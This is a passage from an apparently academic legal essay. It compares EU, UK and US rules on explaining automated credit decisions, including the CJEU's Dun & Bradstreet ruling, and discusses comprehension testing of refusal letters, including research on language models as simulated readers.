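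The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B objected that complying would reveal a trade secret. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and an Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The ruling became final. D&B disclosed nothing more, but Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued again.

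The explanation D&B gave CK was vague and, worse, the new court noticed that it didn't seem to match the result. It made her credit standing look very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert to specify what D&B had to disclose. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
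- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to hand over a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the explanation against them.

The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used, even if the process is complicated.

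The CJEU based this on the purpose of the right. Someone who faces a fully automated decision can give her view of it and contest it, and she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons. The judges also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese words suggest useful information, the Romanian word suggests relevant information, and the English and German words can mean intelligible or valuable. The CJEU decided that these meanings complement each other, so an explanation needs both the right content and enough clarity.

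The expert's list shows the risk of asking a technical specialist what a lay recipient needs. The list would have helped another specialist audit the score, but CK could probably have done little with the formula. The list also included her data and the value for each factor. If D&B had put these into plain words, she might have spotted a wrong address or objected to the use of her sex. The CJEU ruled only that a formula alone is not enough, so a company can still attach one.

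The judgment helps CK less with checking whether a plain explanation is true. She can see her own data, but the ruling does not entitle her to the other scores on the expert's list. If D&B believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much CK may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In practice, someone else may have to check whether the explanation CK reads is true.

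### What the counterfactual leaves open

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK "the extent to which a variation" in her data would have led to a different result. The suggestion is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and the bank would quote it in defence of its letter.

The suggestion does not fit well with the purpose the judges had just described. If CK learned that she would have got the contract at another address, she would have a reason to complain. But when the loan applicant learns that another $10,000 would have got her the loan, she knows how to meet the bank's requirement but has little reason to think it was wrong. She also can't tell from a counterfactual which input mattered most.

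A bank that relied on this suggestion would also have to explain which personal data it used, as the preceding paragraph of the judgment requires. The letter mentions only the applicant's balance, though the model also uses her age. One judge could therefore accept the letter as a counterfactual, and another could reject it for leaving out her age. The CJEU left that choice to national courts by writing that they "could" find a counterfactual sufficient.

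### The average member of the audience

Article 12 of the GDPR requires the information that organisations give people to be concise, transparent, "intelligible" and easy to access, and to use "clear and plain language". In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities define "intelligible" information as information that "an average member of the intended audience" should understand. They expect an organisation to use what it knows about the people whose data it collects to work out what those people would understand.

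This reader resembles the EU's average consumer but is the average member of a narrower group. A bank writing to refused applicants has to consider them in particular, and they may have less experience with financial documents than the public as a whole. A standard based on the average member still leaves out a confused minority, so the bank's letter could count as intelligible even if many readers took it as a promise.

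The CJEU set a higher aim by saying that Article 12 is meant to ensure that the data subject "is able fully to understand" what she receives. Read literally, that refers to CK herself. A bank can't check in advance whether each of thousands of recipients will fully understand a letter, so the guidelines' average member is easier to work with. But a court hearing one disappointed applicant's case may find the CJEU's wording more natural.

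### Newer rights in the EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one that assesses creditworthiness, and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

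On the wording of the amended AI Act, this right, set out in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendment moved the main obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the amended text, in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for these systems, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide, had also given 2 August 2026 as the start date before the amendment.

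A bank could dispute this by arguing that nobody can claim an explanation yet. The provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so on this reading no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The best answer is that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. The official reasons for the delay, published on EUR-Lex, also concern technical standards and national authorities that are running late, and a bank needs neither to tell someone why it refused them. On the text alone, that answer seems stronger to me, but a court has the final say.

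Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR already covers a fully automated refusal, so Article 86 matters most when a loan officer makes the decision after seeing the model's score. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The article itself does not mention that purpose, and a bank might try to satisfy the "main elements" requirement with "your finances and our risk score".

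Lenders have had a more specific duty since 20 November 2026, when Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive began to apply through each country's legislation. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask for a review. Unlike the GDPR right that CK used, this one applies even if the decision was not fully automated. The directive lists the topics the explanation must cover but does not describe the reader who should be able to understand it.

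The UK's Article 22C, in force since February 2026, is vaguer. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give her information about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not specify what information, or how well she must understand it. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, and UK residents can still use their right of access to ask about the logic of a decision. UK courts may consider the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case but do not have to follow it. UK financial firms have a separate duty to test some of what they send to customers.

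### Principal reasons in American credit law

American credit law concentrates on content. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the creditor to state the principal ones. It is not enough to tell her that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the bank's internal standards. The official commentary on the regulation adds more detail:

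- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the creditor actually considered or scored.
- The creditor must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant.
- More than four reasons are unlikely to help her.
- The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

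None of these requirements depends on what an applicant would understand, although the guideline of four reasons is based on a guess about how much information she can use.

For a credit scoring system, the commentary accepts two methods of choosing the principal reasons. The creditor can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who reached the pass mark or came in slightly above it. For factor *j*, the calculation is:

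gapⱼ = comparison group's average points for *j* − applicant's points for *j*

The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her balance and 12 for her income. If the creditor compares her with all applicants, who average 35 and 18, her gaps are 15 and 6, and her balance is the main reason. If it compares her with applicants who narrowly passed, who average 28 and 24, her gaps are 8 and 12, and her income is the main reason. The creditor could lawfully use either method. With two factors it would probably report both, but with the 23 inputs in Xuan and colleagues' credit records, the methods could produce different lists of four reasons.

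When a score is the sum of separate points for each factor, comparing the applicant with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP with the signs reversed. American lenders have therefore been sending applicants notices that resemble feature attributions, without the scores, for decades. Applicants may misread these notices in the same ways that people misread feature attributions. An applicant who reads "number of accounts", for instance, cannot tell whether she has too many or too few.

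The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a creditor cannot use a model if the model's complexity prevents the creditor from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In 2023 it added that a creditor cannot tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if that reason does not accurately describe why it made the decision. The circulars state the agency's view and can be withdrawn, but the duty to give specific, accurate reasons would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

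### Colorado combines a reader with a list

Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It replaces a 2024 act that the state never implemented. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

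Colorado published draft rules in August 2026, revised them on 6 October and took comments until 26 October. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required every notice to be understandable "considering the vulnerabilities or unique characteristics" of the consumer who receives it. This goes further than the GDPR guidelines, which assume an average reader, and is closer to the rule in *Rogers v Whitaker*, which took account of what a particular patient cared about. Taken literally, the August wording would require a bank to know a great deal about each applicant. The draft's only example, using plain language and avoiding jargon, is less demanding. Notices also had to be accurate and not misleading.

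The draft then listed what a company must tell someone within 30 days of an adverse decision. The list included:

- what the company decided, and what part the automated system and any human reviewers played
- the principal reasons, with specificity
- any inference or risk score behind those reasons, and the personal data it came from
- any fact that led to automatic denial
- how to correct data and request human review.

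A company that could not explain how its system influenced the decision would break the rule for that reason alone, so buying a model that nobody at the company can explain would be risky.

The department's sample wording shows how little a listed item can convey. In one example, a school awards a student half the tuition fee, and the notice gives the principal reasons as "your income, financial information contained in your bank statements, and your High School GPA". The student has to work out which way each factor counted. The grades were presumably too low, but the income may have been too high, since scholarships often go to students who need the money. In a much better example, a home buyer learns that her income is above the programme's limit of $75,000, which she can check against her payslips.

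Contestability makes a similar criticism in *Making review rights usable*, its comment on the October draft. An employer that writes only that it considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If it writes that its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires 12, she can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. Contestability asks for reasons at that level of detail.

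Businesses mainly wanted more time and certainty. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this policy does not define such violations and would not bind the state later. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

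The laws compare as follows:

| Law | Whose understanding counts | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | An average member of the audience, according to official guidelines | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data the company used |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody specific ("clear and meaningful") | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
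| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Nobody specific ("clear and comprehensible") | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| UK, Article 22C | Nobody specific | Information about the decision |
| US Regulation B | Nobody specific | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado's August draft | The consumer who receives the notice | A detailed list, including principal reasons, inferences and scores |

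### The loan letter under two of these laws

Regulation B and the GDPR give very different results for the bank's letter. Suppose again that the bank uses the invented rule, which ignores income and requires a much higher balance from applicants aged 33 or older. An American bank could not use this exact rule, because Regulation B bars scoring systems from counting age against applicants who are 62 or older. We can assume that the American version exempts those applicants from the higher balance requirement and that the bank can show its system is statistically sound.

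Under Regulation B, the bank could write, "We refused your application because of your current account balance," which is specific and true. Age was not a reason, since at 32 the applicant faced the lower threshold, and the bank could not cite her income because the model ignores it. The original letter would also satisfy the regulation, because it names the balance. The regulation does not require the bank to give advice about $14,000, and its rule on reasons does not cover whether such advice is sound. The applicant would need a different law, such as one on deceptive practices, to complain about unsound advice.

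Under the GDPR, the bank would have to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. With a rule this simple, it could do so in a few words:

> Our system looked at your age and your current account balance. Applicants under 33 need more than $13,000. Applicants aged 33 or older need more than $30,000.

An average applicant could understand this and would see that her plan was going to fail. The original letter never mentions age, so it would probably be inadequate.

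The bank could reply by citing the CJEU's remark about counterfactuals. It could also claim that its thresholds are trade secrets, and a court or authority would then have to weigh that claim against her interest in knowing them. Finally, it could argue that the right exists mainly to help people contest a decision, and that her age had nothing to do with this one. This last argument is weak because an applicant cannot object to the use of her age if she does not know about it, and the age rule is the part she would be most likely to challenge.

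If the bank instead uses a neural network with 23 inputs, the American notice is still short, because the bank only has to identify up to about four factors. Under the GDPR, however, the bank can no longer state the whole rule in three sentences. It has to choose which principles to describe and hope that a court agrees with its choice.

Regulation B gives the applicant the reasons for the refusal, and the GDPR helps her contest it, but neither law is mainly about what she wants to do next. The GDPR notice above would show her that her savings plan will fail, but only because the rule happens to be simple. A materiality test like the one in consent law would cover her plan directly if it counted reapplying as a choice that matters.

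### Fixed lists and open standards

The strongest argument for a fixed list is that the bank, the applicant and the regulator can all tell from the letter alone, without a survey, whether the bank has followed it. A list suits decisions that a bank makes thousands of times a year, because lawmakers can decide once what the letter must contain instead of leaving courts to decide case by case. It also helps people whose losses are too small to justify a long lawsuit. CK had a final ruling in her favour in 2019 and was still waiting for an adequate explanation in 2025, over a contract worth €10 a month.

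Checking an explanation against a list of required items doesn't show whether the reader learned anything from it. Colorado's August draft accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason, although a reader would not know which condition, which record or what to correct. Lists also cover only the problems their drafters thought of. For example, a requirement to state the principal reasons doesn't address advice that expires on the applicant's birthday. Lawmakers could add an item for that, for instance by requiring a version of the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, but someone has to discover the problem first.

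Courts can apply an open standard to a misleading letter that nobody foresaw, and to new formats and different readers. But the standard also creates uncertainty, because a bank trying to comply must predict how a court will understand "meaningful". A bank that would rather reveal little can give a vague answer and wait for someone to sue. D&B's "equal weighting" was an empty answer given under an open standard. The expert's list would have caused the opposite problem, because D&B could have supplied every item on it without helping CK understand any more.

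Colorado's draft combines the two, which gives the bank a minimum it can check and still lets a regulator object to a letter that contains every item but misleads people. The combination works only if the regulator does not treat the list as sufficient. The draft describes "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, so a company that copied those words would have a good argument that it had complied, even if most recipients misunderstood them.

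The loan applicant would get less from the combination than other people in Colorado. Under the August draft, a lender that sends the notice required by federal credit law could rely on the reasons in that notice and would have to add only details about the system, the data and her rights. She could find out through a link that the model used her age, but the reason given for her refusal could still be as short as "current account balance".

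## Testing an explanation before people receive it

Colorado's regulator can check a notice against a list in a few minutes, but cannot tell from that check what recipients will conclude. Drug regulators face the same problem with medicine leaflets and labels, so they have companies test the text on readers before selling the product.

### Twenty people and a leaflet

For medicines authorised since 30 October 2005, EU law has required the package leaflet to reflect "consultations with target patient groups". The law does not prescribe a method. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one in an annex, and lets a company use another if it can justify the choice. The annex's method has four steps:

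1. The company writes 12 to 15 questions about the points that matter most for using the medicine safely, and tries them out on three to six people. The questions use different words from the leaflet, so that nobody can answer by matching phrases.
2. An interviewer gives each participant a full-colour mock-up and asks them to find each answer, put it in their own words and say what they would do. The interviewer also notes where people get lost.
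3. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten gives satisfactory results.
4. It tests the same version on ten more.

Participants should resemble the patients who will take the medicine. The guideline excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and asks companies to try to include people who find written information difficult.

A leaflet passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the guideline expresses as 16 out of 20. The rule applies to each question separately, so a company cannot offset a bad result on one question with a good result on another. The 16 people can be different for each question. The annex is only an illustration, and regulators may accept other criteria for other methods.

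Researchers have used the same approach on other documents. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) describes a test of a summary explaining why the European Medicines Agency had approved a medicine. Forty people took part, in four rounds of ten.

### What 16 out of 20 shows

Twenty people are a small sample, so a poor text can pass by luck. If a share *p* of the public understands a point, the chance that at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen readers understand it is

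P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, added up for k = 16 to 20

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the 20 readers understand. For *p* = 0.8, the five terms are 0.218, 0.205, 0.137, 0.058 and 0.012, which add up to 0.63. The last column below gives the chance of passing 12 such questions, if the results for different questions are independent:

| Share of the public who understand each point | Chance of passing one question | Chance of passing all 12 |
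|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | Almost none |
| 80% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 96% | 59% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 97% |

Someone who misreads one point often misreads others, so the true figures in the last column are probably higher. Even so, the rule against averaging makes the whole test much stricter than a single question.

That strictness helps less when one misreading causes most of the harm. If, as before, 30 of every 100 readers take the bank's letter as a promise, the letter would still pass a test question on that point almost one time in four.

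Repeated testing makes a company more likely to pass by luck. Suppose a company keeps testing new groups of ten people, but its revisions don't improve understanding of a particular point. It stops when at least eight people in a group get the point right, then tests ten more and counts both groups. If 70% of the public understands the point, the company has about a 50% chance of getting at least 16 correct answers out of 20, compared with 24% in a single test of 20 people. The regulator has some protection because the company must submit every version it tested, along with the answers.

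Small tests are much better at finding misreadings than at measuring how common they are. If 10% of the public would misread a sentence in a certain way, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 readers will do so (1 − 0.9²⁰). An interviewer can then find out why by asking readers what they think the sentence means, and the company can fix it.

### A target set in advance

American shoppers buy non-prescription drugs without a doctor to explain them, so federal law requires label text that the "ordinary individual" is likely to read and understand under normal conditions of purchase and use. A regulation adds that this includes "individuals of low comprehension". These phrases describe imaginary readers much like the ones courts use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test labels on people, and its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription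 Drug Products* (2010) recommends how to run those tests.

The company first lists the messages that consumers must understand. Before the study begins, it sets a comprehension target for each of the most important messages, based on how serious a misunderstanding would be. FDAnews' *OTC Labeling Guidance Targets 90 Percent Comprehension Goal* reported on an earlier draft, but the final guidance gives no fixed percentage.

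The FDA also wants the result to allow for chance, so a label meets its target only if the whole 95% confidence interval (the range of public comprehension rates reasonably consistent with the sample) is above that target. If 16 of 20 people understand a message, which is the EU's passing score, the interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so the result would not establish that even 60% of the public understands it. To show that more than 80% do, a company testing 200 people would need at least 172 of them to answer correctly.

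Education is a poor guide to how well someone reads, so the guidance recommends a short literacy test for every participant. The sample should include enough weak readers for the company to report their results separately.

The guidance also covers guessing. Someone who guesses whether it is "okay or not okay" for a man with diabetes to take a drug will be right half the time, so the interviewer should ask why. Multiple-choice questions should offer "I don't know". They should not offer "talk to a doctor" when that is the correct answer, because people pick it when they are unsure.

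Even a successful study does not predict what consumers will do with the drug. The FDA tests that in a separate study in which people use the drug.

### British banks choose their own measure

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has rules for communications more like the bank's letter. Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.5 Consumer Duty*, a firm's communications to retail customers must be "likely to be understood" by them and must equip them to make informed decisions. "Where appropriate", the firm must test a communication before sending it and monitor its effects afterwards.

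Testing is more likely to be appropriate when a communication informs an important decision, reaches many customers, or could do significant harm if misunderstood. All three apply to a standard letter that tells refused applicants how much to save. The rules cover communications before and after a sale, so they should apply to a British lender's version of the letter.

The FCA sets no sample size or pass mark, but its guidance suggests a way to monitor letters that ask customers to act. If far fewer customers respond than the firm reasonably expected, they probably did not understand the letter. The rewritten loan letter tells applicants to call before they start saving. If hardly anyone called, the bank would have reason to investigate, although some applicants may have given up on the loan.

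Firms have used this freedom unevenly. The FCA surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 for *Consumer understanding* (2026). Some said they had tested their communications but provided little evidence of it. Several treated sales figures or a lack of complaints as evidence of understanding, which the FCA does not consider reliable.

One firm did better by testing material about new products on customers in vulnerable circumstances and redrafting it until people correctly recalled at least 80% of the key points. But recall is a weak measure of whether people understand an AI explanation, because an applicant could remember the $14,000 figure and still wrongly believe that it guarantees her a loan.

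### A test for the loan letter

A better test would check what readers conclude from the letter, including conclusions it does not support. The questions below are for the rewritten letter. It tells the applicant that the model would have approved her with $14,000 and everything else the same, warns that the bank could still refuse her later, and asks her to call with her plan. Participants imagine that they are 32 and have just received this letter.

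| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| With everything else the same, what balance would have led the bank to approve you? | $14,000 | Missing the main point |
| Do you owe the bank money because of this letter? | No | Taking the $14,000 as a fee |
| Has the bank promised you a loan once you have $14,000? | No | Reading the advice as a promise |
| You want to save for two years. What should you do first? | Call the bank | Missing the next step |
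| In two years you have $14,000 and earn $5,000 more. Will the bank approve you? | Cannot tell from this letter | Believing the advice will still hold |
| Did your balance count against you more than your age or income did? | Cannot tell from this letter | Taking the suggested change as the main reason |
| With your present balance, would a higher income have been enough? | Cannot tell from this letter | Guessing about other routes to a loan |
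| Your brother's balance is also $4,000. Would $14,000 have got him a loan? | Cannot tell from this letter | Applying the advice to someone else |

The last four questions use the method of Xuan and colleagues, who scored people on recognising what cannot be determined from an explanation. The first four have definite answers, so a reader who answers "cannot tell" every time gets only half the marks. The correct answers depend on the explanation's wording. For example, if the bank adds a list of its main reasons, readers should be able to answer the question about the balance.

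Some readers will know that the bank has promised nothing and still feel sure of approval. Asking them separately what the bank has promised and what they expect to happen in two years catches this mistake, which is like McGee's.

The answer sheet needs "I don't know" for people who have not understood the letter, as well as "cannot tell from this letter" for people who have noticed what it leaves out. Someone who says "I don't know" is in less danger than someone who confidently says "yes", since she is more likely to ask before she starts saving. For each question, the bank should therefore report the shares of people who understood, were unsure, and were misled.

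Guessing could inflate the figures. Suppose 70% of readers know the correct answer and the rest choose at random among "yes", "no" and "cannot tell". About 80% will then appear to understand, and the letter's chance of passing with 20 readers rises from 24% to 63%. Asking readers to explain their answers exposes most lucky guesses.

The order of the questions matters too. A question that mentions a higher income in two years reminds readers that their circumstances will change, which the letter was supposed to do. The interviewer should start with an open question, such as what the reader would do next, and ask the specific ones later.

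The bank could begin by interviewing people in rounds of ten, revising the letter each time someone misreads it in a new way. It would then need a larger test on new people to measure the mistakes that remain. Suppose it decides in advance that the letter is acceptable only if fewer than 10% of the public would believe approval in two years is certain. By the FDA's statistical method, the letter would pass if no more than 11 of 200 participants made that mistake. A test on 20 people could not show that the letter meets this target, because even if none of them made the mistake, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

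A separate group should read the bank's original letter and answer the same four "cannot tell" questions, because comparing the groups would show the effect of the new wording. The bank still has to check each letter against the model.

### Simulated readers

A bank might replace these participants with language models to save money. Arbel cites an estimate that each survey by the US federal government costs $65,000, and proposes that regulators use simulated people to test disclosures cheaply.

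Asking a model directly what a reasonable person would think is a poor test, because the model may repeat case law from its training data or give the answer it infers the user wants. Arbel instead treated each new session with a model as a separate participant in a randomised experiment. A session keeps no memory of earlier ones, so the model cannot adjust its answers to look consistent. About half the sessions received a persona, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner with a high school education, and the rest received none, for comparison.

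Arbel repeated three studies of human judgment in this way, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions:

- In Jaeger's study of negligence, people blamed someone much more for skipping a precaution that 90% of people took than one that 10% took, and its cost made little difference.
- In Roseanna Sommers's study of consent, a customer buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. The clerk lies either about what the product is or about the points. People said the lie about the points would matter more to the customer, yet they also thought he had consented more in that case.
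- In a study of hidden fees by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, a flyer promised no fee, but the small print allowed a charge of $2.99 per payment. People thought a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and found it unfair.

The models mostly reproduced these patterns. Six of the seven models in the negligence study gave more weight to what other people do than to cost. Seven of eight models rated consent higher after the lie about the points, and seven of eight rated that lie as mattering more. All eight put the three ratings of the hidden fee in the same order as the human participants did.

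The sizes of the effects matched much less well. With personas, the average results for the first two studies were:

| Change in rating | Humans | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blame, if the skipped precaution was common instead of rare (21-point scale) | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Blame, if the skipped precaution was cheap instead of expensive (21-point scale) | 1.11 | 4.41 |
| How much the lie mattered, if it was about the points instead of the product (7-point scale) | 0.85 | 1.40 |
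| Consent, if the lie was about the points instead of the product (7-point scale) | 1.04 | 0.35 |

The human result for cost was not statistically significant, so the models may have found a real effect that Jaeger's study was too small to detect, or they may have learned from legal texts that cost ought to matter. The models exaggerated three of the effects and shrank the other to a third of its size, so a bank could not apply one standard correction.

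The hidden fee study also compared the models with legally trained people from Harvard and Yale. Five of the eight models gave ratings closer to those of ordinary people than to those of the legally trained group, but a split like that could easily happen by chance. Giving the models personas moved their ratings slightly towards those of ordinary people on average.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying "what tends to matter" than at estimating how much it matters. They could therefore help a bank choose between two letters, but a pass mark depends on the kind of number they get wrong. The three studies asked people to judge blame, consent and fairness. A simulated person could make the same judgments as ordinary people and still read a loan letter far more accurately than they would.

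### Do they make the same mistakes?

The most direct evidence from 2026 suggests that, with ordinary prompting, simulated readers understand far more than the real readers they represent. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used nearly 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren gave to reading questions. Six language models were asked to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old, with prompts noting that such a pupil might get some answers wrong.

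The children in the main comparison group got 69% of the answers right, and the models got between 96% and 98%. Giving all the instructions in Norwegian did not fix this mismatch. The models' scores also varied much less than the children's, and random guessing came closer to the children's spread of scores than any model did. Within the model families that Balog and Bakken compared, the more capable model matched the children less closely, so newer models will not necessarily be better substitutes.

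Errors of that size would make a comprehension test useless. A question that 69% of real readers can answer has about a 20% chance of passing when tested on 20 of them. If it were tested on simulated readers who answer correctly 96% of the time, it would almost always pass.

Children reading Norwegian school texts differ greatly from adults reading about a loan, and the researchers did not ask what a text leaves unanswered. But in both cases a model can use everything in the text at once, while a person may forget or skip a sentence. Balog and Bakken reduced this advantage by making the model extract a limited number of facts from the text and answer from those alone. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which is about science news, also makes simulated readers answer from a limited memory, and it accepts "I don't know" as an answer.

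Models can also make mistakes that people don't. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to reproduce human biases and added new ones. A bank that relied on simulated readers could rewrite sentences that people already understand and overlook some that they misread.

However, some evidence suggests that models can approximate human readers. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) cites research in which models misunderstood one type of "garden path" sentence much as people do. These sentences lead the reader to expect the wrong grammar, as in "The horse raced past the barn fell." *ConSim* (2025), which used models to evaluate AI explanations, notes that conclusions from simulated users tend to agree with those from human studies, but it presents the simulation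 as an approximation that can show where a human study would be worthwhile.

A bank could use the experiment on credit explanations to check its simulated readers. In that experiment, people who saw only a feature attribution correctly answered "cannot tell" 28.7% of the time. The bank could ask its simulated readers the same questions and see whether they fail about as often, and on the same questions. If they get nearly everything right, the bank should not use them to estimate how customers will do.

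Simulated people may be more useful for improving the questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 simulated people with different backgrounds and examines their reasoning to see whether they interpret a survey question as its author intended. Human participants then answer the corrected survey. Before the bank pays anyone to take the loan test, this method might reveal that some people take "will the bank approve you" to mean "does the bank usually approve people like you".

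### What a pass leaves open

A good overall score can hide a group that does badly. According to the FCA, 34% of UK adults have poor or low financial numeracy. If 55% of them and 95% of everyone else understand a letter, the overall rate is 81%, even though nearly half of the people with weak numeracy misunderstand it. The bank would have to report this group's results separately, as the FDA recommends for weak readers, and test enough people in the group for the result to be reliable.

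The people in the test should also resemble those who receive the letter. Refused applicants would be a better sample than the bank's existing customers. Existing customers may be easy to recruit, but many have been approved for loans before. The bank should not test the letter on people who are waiting for its decision.

The test conditions also make the text look more effective than it is. Participants in the EU's method sit with an interviewer who asks them to look for particular information, and American participants know that they can consult the label. The results therefore show whether people can find and understand a warning when someone asks about it, but a person at home may never look. Motley's warnings in tiny print on the bottom of a box would fail there, regardless of their content.

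Whoever writes the questions can strongly influence the result. The EU guideline forbids easy questions meant to guarantee success, and regulators can inspect the questionnaire. The bank's letter doesn't normally go through this kind of approval, so the bank could ask ten questions about what the letter says, leave out the one about the savings plan, and report an excellent score. It may also omit that question in good faith because its staff didn't foresee the mistake. Open interviews reduce this risk, and so does having an outsider choose the questions.

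Choosing a pass mark also means choosing how many misled people to accept. The EU's pass mark of 16 out of 20 allows four people to fail each question, even one about a serious side effect. If four fail and the test group is representative, 20% of the public will fail to find or understand the information. Under American advertising law, a court or the FTC could well call that a significant minority if these people came to believe something false. But some of the four may only have failed to find the answer, which is another reason to count misled readers separately.

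The FDA's approach of setting the target by the harm at stake suits the bank better than one fixed figure. A phone call would usually correct the belief that $14,000 is a fee. An applicant who believes that it guarantees a loan could lose two years, so the bank should tolerate less of that mistake. But the bank cannot use statistics to decide whether the limit should be 10% or 5%, and if it chooses alone, it has an interest in choosing a limit it can meet.

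Finally, the letter that passes the test may differ from the one an applicant gets, because the bank fills in different figures for each person. The EU guideline sometimes allows evidence from tests of similar leaflets, and a bank could reasonably test a template and rely on the result for letters made from it. It should test the template again if a new version adds a second suggested change, because readers may not realise that they need to make both.

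### Whether a pass would protect the bank in court

A bank with a good test result would show it to a court. But American courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, so the bank could not expect the result to end the case. Hurwitz and Lu also found that breaking a standard is rarely enough to lose a case. Courts look at what the standard is supposed to prove, whether it applies to the defendant and the risk in question, whether it reflects what people knew at the time, and whether a reliable expert presents it.

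These considerations would make some test results much more useful than others. If the applicant says she took the letter as a guarantee, a test that asked 200 refused applicants whether they read it that way would be strong evidence for the bank. A test of whether readers could recall the $14,000 would hardly help. If the bank ran a test before it added the age limit to its model, the answer key would be wrong for any questions about saving for two years.

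Standards written for AI may carry less weight at first because, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, they are appearing unusually early, before there is much experience of accidents. The EU's AI Act gives more force to harmonised standards, meaning those the EU has formally adopted. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. But that presumption would not settle whether the letter sent to one applicant misled her.

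Testing also creates a record that an applicant could use against the bank. If the bank learned that 15% of readers thought approval was certain and sent the letter anyway, it could no longer argue that it could not have foreseen the mistake. Under the FCA's rules, a firm that finds a problem must investigate it and correct any deficiencies. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a bank not to test.

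Advising a bank that it need not test its letter would be risky. In the UK, the bank might already have a duty to test. Elsewhere, a court could follow Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* and find that a reasonable lender would have tested its letter even if no other lender did. Twenty interviews are cheap for a company that sends thousands of letters, and drug companies have long done similar interviews.

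How much a pass helps the bank also depends on the law under which the applicant sues. Suppose the bank can show that about 3% of refused applicants make her mistake. This would help the bank a great deal in a negligence claim, because it suggests that a reasonable recipient would have understood and that the bank took care to find out. It would help less if she relied on the CJEU's statement that a data subject should be able "fully to understand" what she receives. If the letter was wrong about the model, the fact that 97% of readers understood it would not help the bank.
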